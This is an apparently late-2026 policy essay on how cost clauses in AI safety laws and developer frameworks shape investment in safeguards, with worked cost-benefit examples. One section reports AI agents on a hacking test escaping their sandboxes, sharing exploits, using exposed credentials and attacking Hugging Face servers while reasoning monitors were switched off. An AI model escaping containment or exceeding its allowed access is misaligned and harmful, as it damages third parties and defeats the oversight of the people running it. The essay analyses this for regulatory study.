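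The White House has also urged Congress to override state AI laws. Cooley notes that the California and New York laws remain in force until Congress or a court overrides them. The federal bills that CSIS compared include a duty to mitigate risks, which would raise the same difficulty as Article 55 in Europe unless Congress specified how much mitigation was enough.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, relies on testing instead. It would prohibit developers from deploying advanced systems unless they took part in a federal testing programme. The tests would give officials evidence about a model's dangers, but taking part in them is different from meeting a safety standard.

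### When a competitor does less

Some developers' own frameworks let them do less if a competitor is less careful. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says that OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". OpenAI set four conditions: it would first rigorously confirm that the risks had changed, then publicly acknowledge the adjustment, assess that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause.

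The clause works much like a cost qualifier, although it does not mention money, because a competitor's behaviour changes both the cost and the benefit of a safeguard. Suppose a filter costs a developer $50 million a year in computing and prevents $400 million of expected harm. A competitor then releases an equally capable model with no filter. Nine tenths of the people the filter would have stopped now use the competitor's model, so the filter prevents only $40 million of harm. The developer also loses $100 million because some legitimate customers leave over refused requests. The filter now costs $150 million and prevents $40 million of harm, so the developer could drop it under a cost-benefit test, and even under a gross disproportion test with a factor of 3.

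Even if each figure in that calculation is right, the standard now depends on the least careful company able to build such a model, whereas the American floor for toxic air pollution depends on the best-performing plants. OpenAI's conditions keep the standard above a careless competitor's level, but "more protective" could mean only slightly more protective. OpenAI also makes the assessment itself, and it would gain business by concluding that its safeguards no longer achieved much.

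Anthropic made a broader change in February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the original policy as committing the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next danger level. That commitment did not depend on what other companies did. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July separates the company's own plans from its more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

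The two lists differ substantially. For models that could replace scarce experts in developing new chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic recommends that the industry make theft or misuse unlikely to succeed, even for well-resourced attackers. This would probably require roughly the fourth of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND. Anthropic itself plans to extend its existing protections to more kinds of dangerous request and to advise policymakers on detecting and responding to the threat.

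An appendix sets out when Anthropic will do more because of what its competitors are doing.

| What Anthropic knows | What it commits to do |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable "highly capable" model | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, unless it loses its lead |
| Strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument | Match or exceed their reduction of risk, and delay if necessary |
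| Strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safety measure that Anthropic could adopt at "comparable (or lower) effort or cost" | Make a significant effort to match the result, without necessarily delaying |

The last row is an explicit cost qualifier. It resembles the comparison with similar plants in a BACT review, but a BACT applicant has to show why its own plant is different, whereas Anthropic's commitment begins only once Anthropic has strong evidence that the measure is better and that it could match the competitor's cost. Companies rarely publish what their safety measures cost, so that evidence may seldom exist, and without it the commitment does not apply.

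None of the three rows covers a close competitor with weak safeguards, the case in which a commitment to delay would cost Anthropic most. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz complains that the company is no longer committed to withholding potentially unsafe models if someone else releases one first. That is a fair reading of the commitments. Anthropic also says it would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases, but that is much weaker than committing to pause.

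Anthropic's reason is that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If a careful company paused while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reports that Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared had not yet arisen.

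This is a serious argument about delay, because a pause by one company may achieve little if an equally capable model is available elsewhere. It is less convincing for security and internal monitoring. If Anthropic's model could sabotage Anthropic's own research, monitoring it would be just as useful even if competitors were careless. The argument is also weaker if a law binds every competitor, because no developer could then win customers by leaving out a required safeguard, though the safeguard would still cost money. Anthropic itself thinks the best way to carry out its recommendations would be third-party oversight of all relevant developers.

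Competitor clauses could also acquire legal force. California requires a large developer to comply with its own framework, so a developer whose framework included such a clause could relax its safeguards and still comply. Whether this applies to OpenAI or Anthropic depends on the documents they use to meet legal requirements, which are separate from the ones containing their competitor clauses. OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to cover specific legal obligations, and Anthropic handles statutory requirements in its own compliance documents.

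The table matches each phrase to the cost test it most resembles. Several matches are loose because lawmakers rarely specified what officials should compare.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | Key words | Closest cost test |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 9, 2021 draft | Nobody, since lawmakers changed it | "as far as possible" | Technical feasibility |
| AI Act, Article 9, final text | Providers of high-risk systems, once the postponed rules apply | "technically feasible", "reasonably", "appropriate balance" | Technical feasibility, softened by an unspecified weighing of costs |
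| AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of models with systemic risk | "assess and mitigate" | None stated |
| EU Code of Practice | Companies that signed it | "proportionate", "appropriate", "acceptable" | Cost-benefit or gross disproportion, depending on how the AI Office reads it |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | Developers with revenue above $500 million, for the framework duty | "write, implement, comply with" | None for safety measures, and a crude affordability test for coverage |
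| New York's original RAISE Act | Nobody, since the legislature amended it before it took effect | "unreasonable risk of critical harm" | Cost-benefit |
| Negligence law | Any developer that owes a duty of care | "reasonable care" | Cost-benefit |
| Trump's executive order | Federal agencies | "minimally burdensome" | None, because it considers only the burden |
| OpenAI's competitor clause | OpenAI, voluntarily | "without comparable safeguards" | Cost-benefit, with the benefit depending on competitors |
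| Anthropic's competitor commitments | Anthropic, voluntarily | "comparable (or lower) effort or cost" | Comparison with similar firms, as under BACT |

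## Whether a cost clause would let AI developers under-invest

Someone who opposed a cost clause for frontier AI could set out the case in five steps:

1. A developer pays the whole cost of a safety measure but would bear only part of the harm from a catastrophe.
2. The developer knows what the measure costs, and the regulator mostly doesn't.
3. Catastrophic risk has no agreed unit, so officials have nothing like dollars per ton to compare.
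4. Competition makes delay the most expensive safety measure of all.
5. A clause that counts the developer's own costs will therefore excuse measures that society should want.

The first four are largely true. The fifth follows for some kinds of cost clause and not for others.

### A developer's share of the harm

The hypothetical developer's $300 million measure is worth $200 million a year to society, because it lowers the yearly chance of a $1 trillion harm by 0.02 percentage points. But suppose the developer could never have to pay more than $50 billion in damages, either because a law caps its liability or because it would run out of money. Its own expected saving is then

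0.0002 × $50 billion = $10 million a year.

Left to itself, the developer would spend at most $10 million on protection worth $200 million to everyone. It would turn down a $50 million measure that gave the same protection, although the benefit would be four times the cost. Economists call a company in this position "judgment-proof", because no court can collect more than the company owns.

A developer has more to lose than damages. If the catastrophe also wiped out $150 billion of the developer's market value, the measure would be worth $40 million to the developer, which is still only a fifth of the measure's value to society.

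This gap is a good reason to have a safety rule, but a weaker reason to exclude cost from it. An official applying a cost-benefit test would compare the $50 million measure with the full $200 million benefit, so the developer would have to adopt it however little it stood to lose in court. The $300 million measure would fail the same test, so excusing the developer from it would not be under-investment by that standard. The developer's limited liability would distort the result only if the test counted the benefit to the developer instead of the benefit to the public.

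A cost clause could easily let AI developers under-invest, because developers usually write the risk assessments. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025) models a developer that is more optimistic than the rest of society about the harm its product will do. Suppose a product is worth $100 to each user, society expects it to do $120 of harm per user to other people, and the developer expects only $60. If the government charges the developer for whatever harm occurs, the developer expects to pay $60 per user and releases the product, although society expects to lose $20 per user. Making developers pay for all the harm they cause therefore isn't enough to prevent such releases. The paper proposes that the regulator decide directly, first whether to approve a release or require a limited trial, and then whether to approve or withdraw the product.

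They assume this optimism without testing for it. But it is plausible, because even the field's pioneers disagree about the risk. Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak openly about the dangers, while Yann LeCun and Richard Sutton have called such concerns overblown. A developer that agreed with LeCun could, in good faith, report that safety measures have a very low benefit.

### What the regulator cannot see

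Suppose the measure costs $150 million a year and its benefit is $200 million, so society should want it. Under a cost-benefit test, the developer can avoid it by convincing the regulator that it costs just over $200 million, about a third more than the true cost. Under a gross disproportion test with a factor of 3, the developer would have to claim more than $600 million, four times the true cost. An exaggeration as large as Cominco's at the Red Dog mine, about two and a half times, would be enough to avoid the measure under the first test but not the second.

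Secrecy can also hurt the company. It hurt Cominco because Alaska had to justify its leniency, while British companies benefited from it because inspectors had to justify asking for more. How much the developer gains from its private knowledge depends largely on which side loses when the figures are missing.

Rival developers may not expose one another's exaggerations. Callander and Li (2024), whose work Guerreiro and colleagues summarise, found that when companies know more than the regulator about a technology's effects, stronger competition makes it harder for the regulator to get reliable information from them.

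In 1974 the economist Martin Weitzman compared two ways a government can regulate companies when they know their costs and it does not. It can set a price on harm and let companies respond, or it can fix the amount of protection. Weitzman showed that fixing the amount works better when each extra unit of protection costs about the same as the last but the damage from falling short rises steeply. Catastrophic risk may well fit that description, which would favour a minimum level of protection that companies could not lower by citing cost. However, officials can set that minimum only if they have a way to measure protection.

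### No equivalent of a ton

American officials divide a scrubber's cost by the tons of pollution it removes. Dividing the measure's $300 million cost by the risk it removes gives $15 billion per percentage point of yearly risk. This figure is less precise than it looks, because nobody can measure the 0.02-point reduction used to calculate it.

| Estimated fall in yearly risk | Value of harm avoided | Cost ÷ benefit | Cost-benefit test | Gross disproportion, factor of 3 | Gross disproportion, factor of 10 |
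|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 points | $20 million | 15 | Excused | Excused | Excused |
| 0.02 points | $200 million | 1.5 | Excused | Must adopt | Must adopt |
| 0.08 points | $800 million | 0.4 | Must adopt | Must adopt | Must adopt |

The highest estimate is forty times the lowest, and regulators have no accident record that would let them reject either. If the developer chooses the estimate, even a factor of 10 won't reliably protect the public.

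Reductions in AI risk also don't add up the way tons of pollution do. Suppose two filters each stop 90 percent of attempts to misuse a model. If their mistakes are unrelated, 1 percent of attempts will get past both, but if they miss the same attempts, 10 percent will and the second filter adds nothing. One developer's cost for a filter is therefore a poor guide to what the same filter is worth to another developer with different protections.

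Narrower units exist. After its AI agents broke into the platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI built a test of how often a model tries to compromise computer infrastructure during a particular set of tasks. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT product. A regulator could use that rate to compare the cost of two safeguards against break-ins, but not to compare either safeguard with a filter for questions about biological weapons. Developers would also have a reason to favour whatever improved the measured rate.

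An affordability test avoids this difficulty because it doesn't require an estimate of the harm, which is one of Driesen's reasons for defending feasibility analysis. The other tests would still face it even with better measurement, if Fraser and Bello y Villarino are right that deciding how much risk is acceptable is a value judgement. Two people could agree on the 0.02 points and still disagree about whether $300 million is too much to pay. Fraser and Bello y Villarino therefore want regulators and the people affected to have a say in the decision.

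### What a delay costs, and to whom

Suppose the same developer finds a serious flaw just before releasing a new model. Fixing it will take three months and lower the yearly chance of the $1 trillion harm from 0.10 to 0.05 percent, a reduction worth $500 million. The new model would have brought in an extra $600 million a month, so the developer puts the cost of waiting at $1.8 billion, six times the cost of the other measure. This is more than three times the benefit, so the developer would be excused even under a gross disproportion test with a factor of 3.

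But much of the $1.8 billion may be a loss only to the developer. Suppose its customers spend $1.5 billion of it on a rival's similar model that doesn't have the flaw. They still get the service, and the rival gets the revenue. Society's loss is then closer to $300 million, which is less than the $500 million benefit. The argument against cost clauses is strongest in this case, because an official who counts the developer's whole loss will excuse the developer from the delay, while one who counts society's loss will require the delay. British nuclear regulation lets operators count lost profit, which would point towards using the $1.8 billion figure.

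If a rule delays every developer, none of them loses customers to a rival, but customers have no similar model to turn to, so more of the $1.8 billion is a real loss to society. People who worry that safety rules will hold back AI's benefits have a better argument against delaying the whole industry than against delaying one company.

Some of them also argue that delay prevents learning. In a 2025 interview that Guerreiro and colleagues quote, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the only way to address AI's risks appropriately was "to ship product and learn". Gans (2024) gives this view some support, arguing that learning about AI's social costs from experience may justify faster adoption, as long as adoption is reversible. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) reach a more cautious conclusion, because uncertainty about possible disasters falls over time, which makes waiting valuable. Much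 depends on whether a developer can undo its mistakes, as it can by withdrawing a product that gives bad advice, but not once someone has stolen and copied its model weights.

Guerreiro and colleagues recommend limited trials, but harm in their model depends on the number of users, so a product with no users does none. Yet the AI model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was an internal one that OpenAI never intended to release.

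Developers sometimes wait despite competition. After the break-in, OpenAI paused one stage of training for two weeks on its newest models intended for release and put its largest training run on hold. Anthropic said it had no need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. OpenAI also slowed work on its Astra model because of the model's hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests this may have been the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its models for that reason.

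Some evidence also comes from before the break-in. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) cites court testimony by Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's safety and security committee. Kolter said the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed and had met no resistance.

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the August pause a positive sign. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), she argues that pacing AI development means giving developers "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, voluntarily or not, and does not require a fixed delay. On that view, the cost of a delay would depend partly on how early a developer starts its safety work. But OpenAI paused only after a public embarrassment, and it restarted its largest run on 28 August. The pause shows that a developer can afford to wait a few weeks, much less than the three months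 in the example.

### Which clauses would excuse too much

Under a strict affordability test, rich developers would rarely qualify for relief, so a cost clause would give them little room to under-invest. A developer with revenue of $30 billion can hardly argue that a $300 million measure threatens its survival. A company with revenue of $250 million could make that argument and under-invest, because the same measure would cost more than its entire revenue.

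Opponents of strict rules reply that without an exemption for smaller companies, only the largest developers would remain in the market. This is probably true, but an exemption would expose the public to the extra risk from the smaller companies' models. Large developers might also be better at winning exemptions if a clause allows them to apply, since a company with billions in revenue could easily afford the $500,000 that some American air permits reportedly cost.

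Another objection is that money spent on a weak measure is no longer available for a better one. Suppose a developer has a fixed safety budget of $400 million. If a rule makes it spend $300 million on a measure that prevents $200 million of harm, it may have to drop another measure that costs the same and prevents $600 million. Masur and Posner's case for cost-benefit analysis is persuasive in that situation. But few developers have a fixed safety budget, and an exemption doesn't oblige a company to spend the savings on safety rather than on more chips.

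The objection is stronger when it concerns staff time rather than money. After the break-in, OpenAI moved staff to security, safety and alignment (making models behave as intended), and reported that the effort had delayed its frontier research. A company can't quickly hire more engineers who know how to secure a research cluster, so a rule that wasted those engineers' time could make the company's models less safe.

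Fraser and Bello y Villarino, drawing on the medical device rules, object that if a rule ignored cost completely, companies would fudge the point at which they stop reducing risk instead of explaining it. This is a convincing argument for letting companies discuss cost, but it does not justify counting revenue that merely moves to a competitor as a cost.

Legislators might also never pass a rule without a cost clause, as the origin of BATNEEC suggests. But Congress passed the floor for toxic air pollution, which is set without regard to cost. And the words "reasonable" and "unreasonable", which allowed cost to be considered, did not save California's SB 1047 or the prohibition in New York's original RAISE Act. Legislators who concede a cost clause may not get a stronger law in return.

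### Ability to pay after a fall in AI shares

On 5 November 2026, the Nasdaq Composite, a technology-heavy American share index, fell 5.5 percent, to about 12 percent below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) reported that investors worried about how companies would finance their AI spending and whether it would pay off.

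A fall in share prices doesn't reduce a developer's revenue, but it can make it harder to raise money. Suppose the developer with revenue of $30 billion spends $40 billion a year and raises the other $10 billion from investors. If they refuse, it has to cut its spending by a quarter, and it could then say with some truth that it can't afford anything new, even though its models would be just as dangerous as before.

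The same fall in value that would strengthen the developer's claim to an exemption can also weaken its own reason to be careful. If the developer was worth $50 billion and could pay no more than that in damages, a 25 percent fall in its value would lower the maximum to $37.5 billion. The $300 million measure would then be worth $7.5 million a year to the developer, down from $10 million.

A regulator can guard against this by considering whether the whole industry would survive, as in the American lead case, or how many customers could share the cost, as in the Greek power station case. Under either approach, that autumn's share prices alone would not have excused a developer, and OpenAI had no listed shares. A regulator could also point out that $300 million is less than 1 percent of the $40 billion the developer in the example chose to spend, so the developer could cover it by buying slightly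 fewer chips.

The risk is greater if officials judge each company separately while investors are refusing to lend. In August, before shares fell, Axios quoted a similar worry about voluntary restraint, that how long the new caution lasted would depend partly on "market pressure".

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The agents that broke into Hugging Face, where people share AI models and data, were taking a hacking test called ExploitGym. Each had to exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Some agents got stuck, escaped from their sandboxes, the isolated virtual computers meant to contain them, and searched the internet for help.

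The agents shared their discoveries on an improvised message board, found exposed login credentials, and eventually ran their own commands on dozens of Hugging Face servers. Most already had the hidden answer by then, but continued because they wrongly believed that OpenAI's grading software would also check how they had found it. About 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack, according to Not For Private Gain.

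OpenAI had tested the models with weaker safeguards than its public products have, to find out what the models could do. It had also not run its monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI writes that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The purpose of the test hardly explains the missing monitors, since a monitor can alert staff without changing what the model does.

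OpenAI does not say why it left the monitors off, and it does not mention cost. It was already monitoring many of its largest training runs and most of its internal coding agents, so it had the technology and could pay for it. A company in that position would struggle to get an exemption under a test based on affordability or on comparison with similar operations.

Cost could still have played a part. The Next Web reports that OpenAI's new monitoring system adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covers, which would be $2 million on a test that used $10 million of computing. Experts cited in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) said the computing OpenAI used to investigate the break-in probably cost $4 million to $15 million, so with hindsight the monitor would have been well worth the money.

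Running the monitor would have looked less attractive before the incident. A developer that put the chance of such an incident at one in ten, and considered only the cost of investigating it, would have expected to save between $400,000 and $1.5 million, and would have left the monitor off. Counting the two-week pause and the harm to Hugging Face and its customers could easily reverse that decision. There is no public evidence that anyone at OpenAI made such a calculation.

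OpenAI's response to the warning signs suggests confusion at least as much as cost-saving. One team saw agents reach the internet in late May. According to Not For Private Gain, staff investigating suspicious activity on 27 June linked it to the hacking test but advised that stopping the test "was not required". In early July the agents crashed an internal server, and OpenAI repaired it and resumed testing within days. The leaders who handled that crash did not know how significant the earlier message board was. Stopping would have caused a delay, but they may not have realised there was a decision to make.

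OpenAI was already subject to a rule against weighing profit in such decisions. When the attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed it to restructure in 2025, one condition was that its directors consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when deciding on safety and security. Not For Private Gain argues that the break-in raises doubts about whether the company has met this condition. But nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the directors heard about the warning signs, and a rule for directors does little if engineers make the decision without telling them what they have seen.

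Most AI safety rules might not have covered the test. Not For Private Gain points out that the framework OpenAI wrote to comply with California's law applies largely to models it has released. European reporting rules may not cover the internal model either, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. Removing a cost clause from a rule that doesn't apply to internal tests would not have added a monitor to this test.

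### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He blames a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". In a newsletter that week, he also wrote that the company had put "growth and speed ahead of safety", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

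Bonta's complaint is therefore mainly about haste. It fits the argument that competition makes delay costly, but he does not accuse OpenAI of rejecting a particular safeguard because of its price. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, came closer to that accusation in June. His lawsuit over harm to ChatGPT users alleged that OpenAI had knowingly put profits over their safety, according to the Washington Examiner's *Florida attorney general sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over deceptive practices* (2026).

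OpenAI has not publicly argued that better safeguards would have cost too much. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified (Boone 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). There is some truth in this, because Anthropic and Meta models have also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. As a legal defence, though, it would resemble the one that failed for the tug owners in *The T.J. Hooper*.

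Bonta writes that governments, businesses and the public should not have to "bear the cost of protecting themselves" from AI companies' unsafe experiments. It is hard to predict whether the lawsuit would shift much of that cost to OpenAI. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that he is seeking $2,500 for each violation of California's Unfair Competition Law by each defendant. The complaint names two OpenAI entities. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each entity, the penalty would be $400,000, a tenth of the lowest estimate for the investigation's computing costs. If it counted one violation by each entity for each of a million misled customers, the penalty would be $5 billion. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations, but those may be hard to identify for a model it never sold.

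The lawsuit offers better evidence that regulators lack information. Bonta says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, although it had publicly disclosed only 27. He also says it answered his subpoenas largely with public material and redacted documents. Pusateri says OpenAI has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and made an extensive and transparent effort to address the problem. No court has yet decided who is right. But if a state with subpoena powers has trouble finding out how often a developer lost control of its agents, a safety regulator would find it even harder to check what a three-month delay would cost.

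## How a cost clause for frontier AI could be written

A legislator who wanted frontier developers to use the best available safety measures could deal with cost in at least six ways. The wordings in the table are only illustrations, and a statute could combine several of them.

| Choice | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| No cost clause | "A developer shall adopt every feasible safety measure." |
| Floor, with cost counting only above it | "A developer shall match the best protection any developer has achieved, and shall do more where the cost is reasonable." |
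| Gross disproportion | "A developer may omit a measure only if it proves that the cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk." |
| Cost judged for the industry | "The regulator shall consider the cost to developers as a whole, not the means of any one developer." |
| Expiring exemptions | "The regulator shall publish each exemption with audited figures, and it shall end after twelve months." |
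| No deployment without the measure | "A developer that cannot afford a required measure shall not deploy the model." |

With no cost clause, the hypothetical developer would have to adopt even the $3 billion measure that prevents only $200 million of harm. This would favour the richest developers and the companies that sell them safety tools. Developers would have no reason to exaggerate costs, since officials would ignore them. But people may still argue about cost in other terms, as happened with medical devices. The word "feasible" leaves room for such arguments, because American courts have read it in workplace law to mean that an industry can comply and survive. A legislator who wanted to exclude cost would have to add "whatever the cost".

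Strictly worded bills are also hard to pass. CSIS found that the most demanding state AI bills failed, while more modest ones that follow existing industry practice became law.

### A floor when there are only five developers

EPA can base the floor for cement kilns' toxic air pollution limits on the best-performing kilns because there are dozens of kilns. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) count only five to ten American companies that build frontier AI systems.

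Suppose there are five frontier AI companies, and a regulator tries the same set of misuse attempts on each company's best model. The attempts succeed 1, 3, 10, 20 and 40 percent of the time.

| Basis for the floor | Attempts that may get through | Developers that must improve |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all five | 14.8 percent | 2 |
| Average of the best two | 2 percent | 4 |
| Best developer | 1 percent | 4 |

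A standard based on the best 12 percent of developers can't be applied directly when there are only five, because 12 percent of five is less than one. The American formula for small industries would average all five instead, and three of them would not have to improve to meet the resulting standard.

A floor based on the best developer is the strictest, but it makes every other developer's duty depend on one company's circumstances. That company might let only 1 percent through because it sells mainly to banks and refuses every question about biology. A rival that serves research hospitals could match that figure only by refusing questions its customers need answered. EPA can put unusual plants in their own subcategory, but if a regulator did this with five frontier developers, each would soon have a category to itself. Every developer would then be the best performer in its category, and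 the floor would require nothing new.

The leader might also keep a good measure to itself. Suppose it invents a filter that costs $50 million a year to run. If its rivals would each have to spend $80 million to match the result, a floor would give the leader a competitive advantage, and so a reason to show the regulator its filter. If they could copy it for $20 million, the leader would do better to keep it secret. Arbel (2026), in *Catalytic Regulation*, describes a similar problem, in which one company pays to develop a safety technique and its competitors use it for free. Arbel suggests letting the inventor patent the technique but requiring it to license the patent to everyone on fair terms. If four rivals each paid $15 million a year, the leader would collect $60 million, more than the filter costs to run.

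Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is more optimistic about leaders. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes a "Race to the Top" in which companies publish safety methods and others adopt them. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This is plausible for practices that help with hiring, but he is describing his own company's influence. A filter that annoys paying customers might not spread as easily.

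Even developers that want to share safety information may hesitate. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, notes that competitors who exchange it directly risk breaking antitrust law, so they would need the government or a private body as a go-between. A regulator with inspectors inside each company could fill this role and could find measures that a company was using but had not disclosed, though not research that the company had decided not to start.

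### A floor above current practice

In August 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposed, in its blueprint *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, that a federal regulator set minimum standards for every large developer's safety framework and update them on a fixed cycle. The regulator would draw on developers' own commitments, independent research, its examiners' findings and advice from the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It would then use its own judgement to set the standards, rather than average what companies do.

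ARI writes that "proven feasibility informs the floor but does not cap it". If one developer demonstrates a stronger measure, the regulator can require that level of protection from everyone in the next cycle. The regulator could also require more than anyone has yet achieved, whereas the American floor for toxic air pollution can't be set that high. The blueprint has no cost exemption.

The clause could let the regulator relax technical requirements from one cycle to the next, but not reduce safety margins. For example, if a new filter made an older one redundant, the regulator could stop requiring the older one as long as no more misuse attempts got through than before. This would prevent developers from weakening their commitments when competition increased. But the rule requires a way to measure safety margins, and only some AI risks have even a rough measure. The regulator may also be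 slow to raise a standard if it can never lower it again.

The regulator's freedom could also work against safety, as EPA's did when it chose settling ponds for power stations' wastewater. A lenient AI regulator could set a low floor in the first cycle, and ARI's ban on lowering it would not require anyone to raise it. Legislators could guard against this by requiring by statute that the floor at least match what the best developer has achieved in comparable conditions.

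A floor based on the best current practice would still be too low if every current method is inadequate. Arbel writes that AI has no equivalent yet of the three-point seat belt, which Volvo introduced in 1959. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls even Anthropic's best practice "woefully inadequate". VandeHei and Allen (2026) write in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released. If those employees are right, such a floor would allow the release of unsafe models.

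ARI would require developers' frameworks to include conditions for halting work. If anyone disputed whether a safeguard was adequate, ARI says the developer should halt further development or deployment until the dispute was resolved. Delay usually benefits the regulated company, as when British power companies gained from the regulator's three-year delay over scrubbers. Under ARI's rule, an AI developer would lose money every week of the halt and would want to produce its evidence quickly.

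Officials could hold up a model indefinitely over a weak objection. ARI would have emergency orders lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend them, but it sets no deadline for ordinary disputes about safeguards. A statute probably should set one.

### Counting cost above the floor

A gross disproportion test would let a developer omit a measure above the floor only if the developer proved that the measure's cost was grossly disproportionate to its benefit. With a factor of 3, the hypothetical developer could avoid the $300 million measure only by showing that its benefit was less than $100 million a year, meaning that it would lower the yearly chance of a $1 trillion harm by less than 0.01 percentage points. Nobody has the data to show this convincingly, so the developer would usually have to adopt the measure.

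The burden of proof therefore matters at least as much as the factor. The test protects the public when evidence is scarce, but it also favours large developers, which can pay economists to make their case. It could be too strict, because a developer might be unable to prove that a measure has almost no value even when that is true. It could also be too lenient if officials accepted the developer's own risk estimate or let it count sales lost to a rival as a cost. The statute could set the factor and exclude those sales.

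If the clause judged cost for the whole industry, a developer could not use its own finances as an excuse. Suppose five developers have combined revenue of $60 billion and a safety measure would cost each of them $300 million. The total is $1.5 billion, or 2.5 percent of their revenue, so the industry can afford the measure even if one developer, with revenue of $250 million, cannot. This test favours the large developers, which would gain the small one's customers if it closed.

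However, the industry is so small that a court might treat the loss of one competitor as evidence that the cost was too high for everyone. A legislator could explicitly rule this out. An industry-wide test offers less protection if all five companies claim they cannot afford to comply after a fall in AI share prices. Basing the test on average revenue over several years would help.

Expiring exemptions would suit a developer with a temporary difficulty, such as a shortage of qualified outside testers. Because developers replace their models quickly, a twelve-month limit would be safer than Europe's reviews every four years, especially if the exemption covered only one named model. The limit could still fail if officials renewed the exemption every year without looking at new evidence. Auditors would also have to check the cost figures, which Illinois does not require.

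Publicity creates a security risk that seldom arises with factories. If a regulator reveals that a developer can't afford to secure its model weights, thieves will know whom to attack. ARI handles a similar problem in its rules on automated AI research by keeping developers' filings confidential and publishing summaries of the safety section. A regulator could likewise publish the reason for an exemption and the cost figures but withhold the technical details.

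An exemption also helps a developer less if other laws still apply. ARI would let states set stricter rules and would not let compliance protect a developer from lawsuits. Mowshowitz quotes Amodei taking much the same position. A developer exempted from adopting a measure under federal law might still have to adopt it in California, or explain to a jury why it had not.

The last choice, no deployment without the measure, protects the public from small developers as well as large ones. The company with revenue of $250 million could raise more money, buy the safeguard from a rival or keep to less dangerous models, but it could not release the dangerous one unprotected. This rule favours rich developers more openly than the others do. It could also apply too late if it covered only public release. The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was never meant for release, so "deploy"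 would have to include internal use, as it does in ARI's blueprint. A thief can steal a model's weights even before internal use, so a developer that could not afford to guard them should not train the model.

### Amodei's plan and the charge of regulatory capture

Amodei's essay of 30 November 2026 proposes a federal law with powers of this kind. According to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), developers would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed private organisations would test the models, and outside evaluators would have roughly the same access as employees. The government could block releases and internal training that posed "an unacceptable risk to the public". A court might consider cost when deciding what is "unacceptable", as it could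 have done with "unreasonable" in New York's original bill.

The plan also includes a waiting period, which VandeHei and Allen put at 60 to 90 days. During that time, a developer could not use a significantly more capable model to improve the next one. The developer could presumably still sell the model, so the wait would mainly slow its research. No developer could argue for a shorter wait because of the expense, and none would fall behind an American rival, because they would all have to wait.

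Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). If no developer waits longer, a floor based on the best current practice would require 14 days, less than a quarter of the shortest period Amodei wants in law. Developers could also avoid the wait by making many small improvements and arguing that none was "significant".

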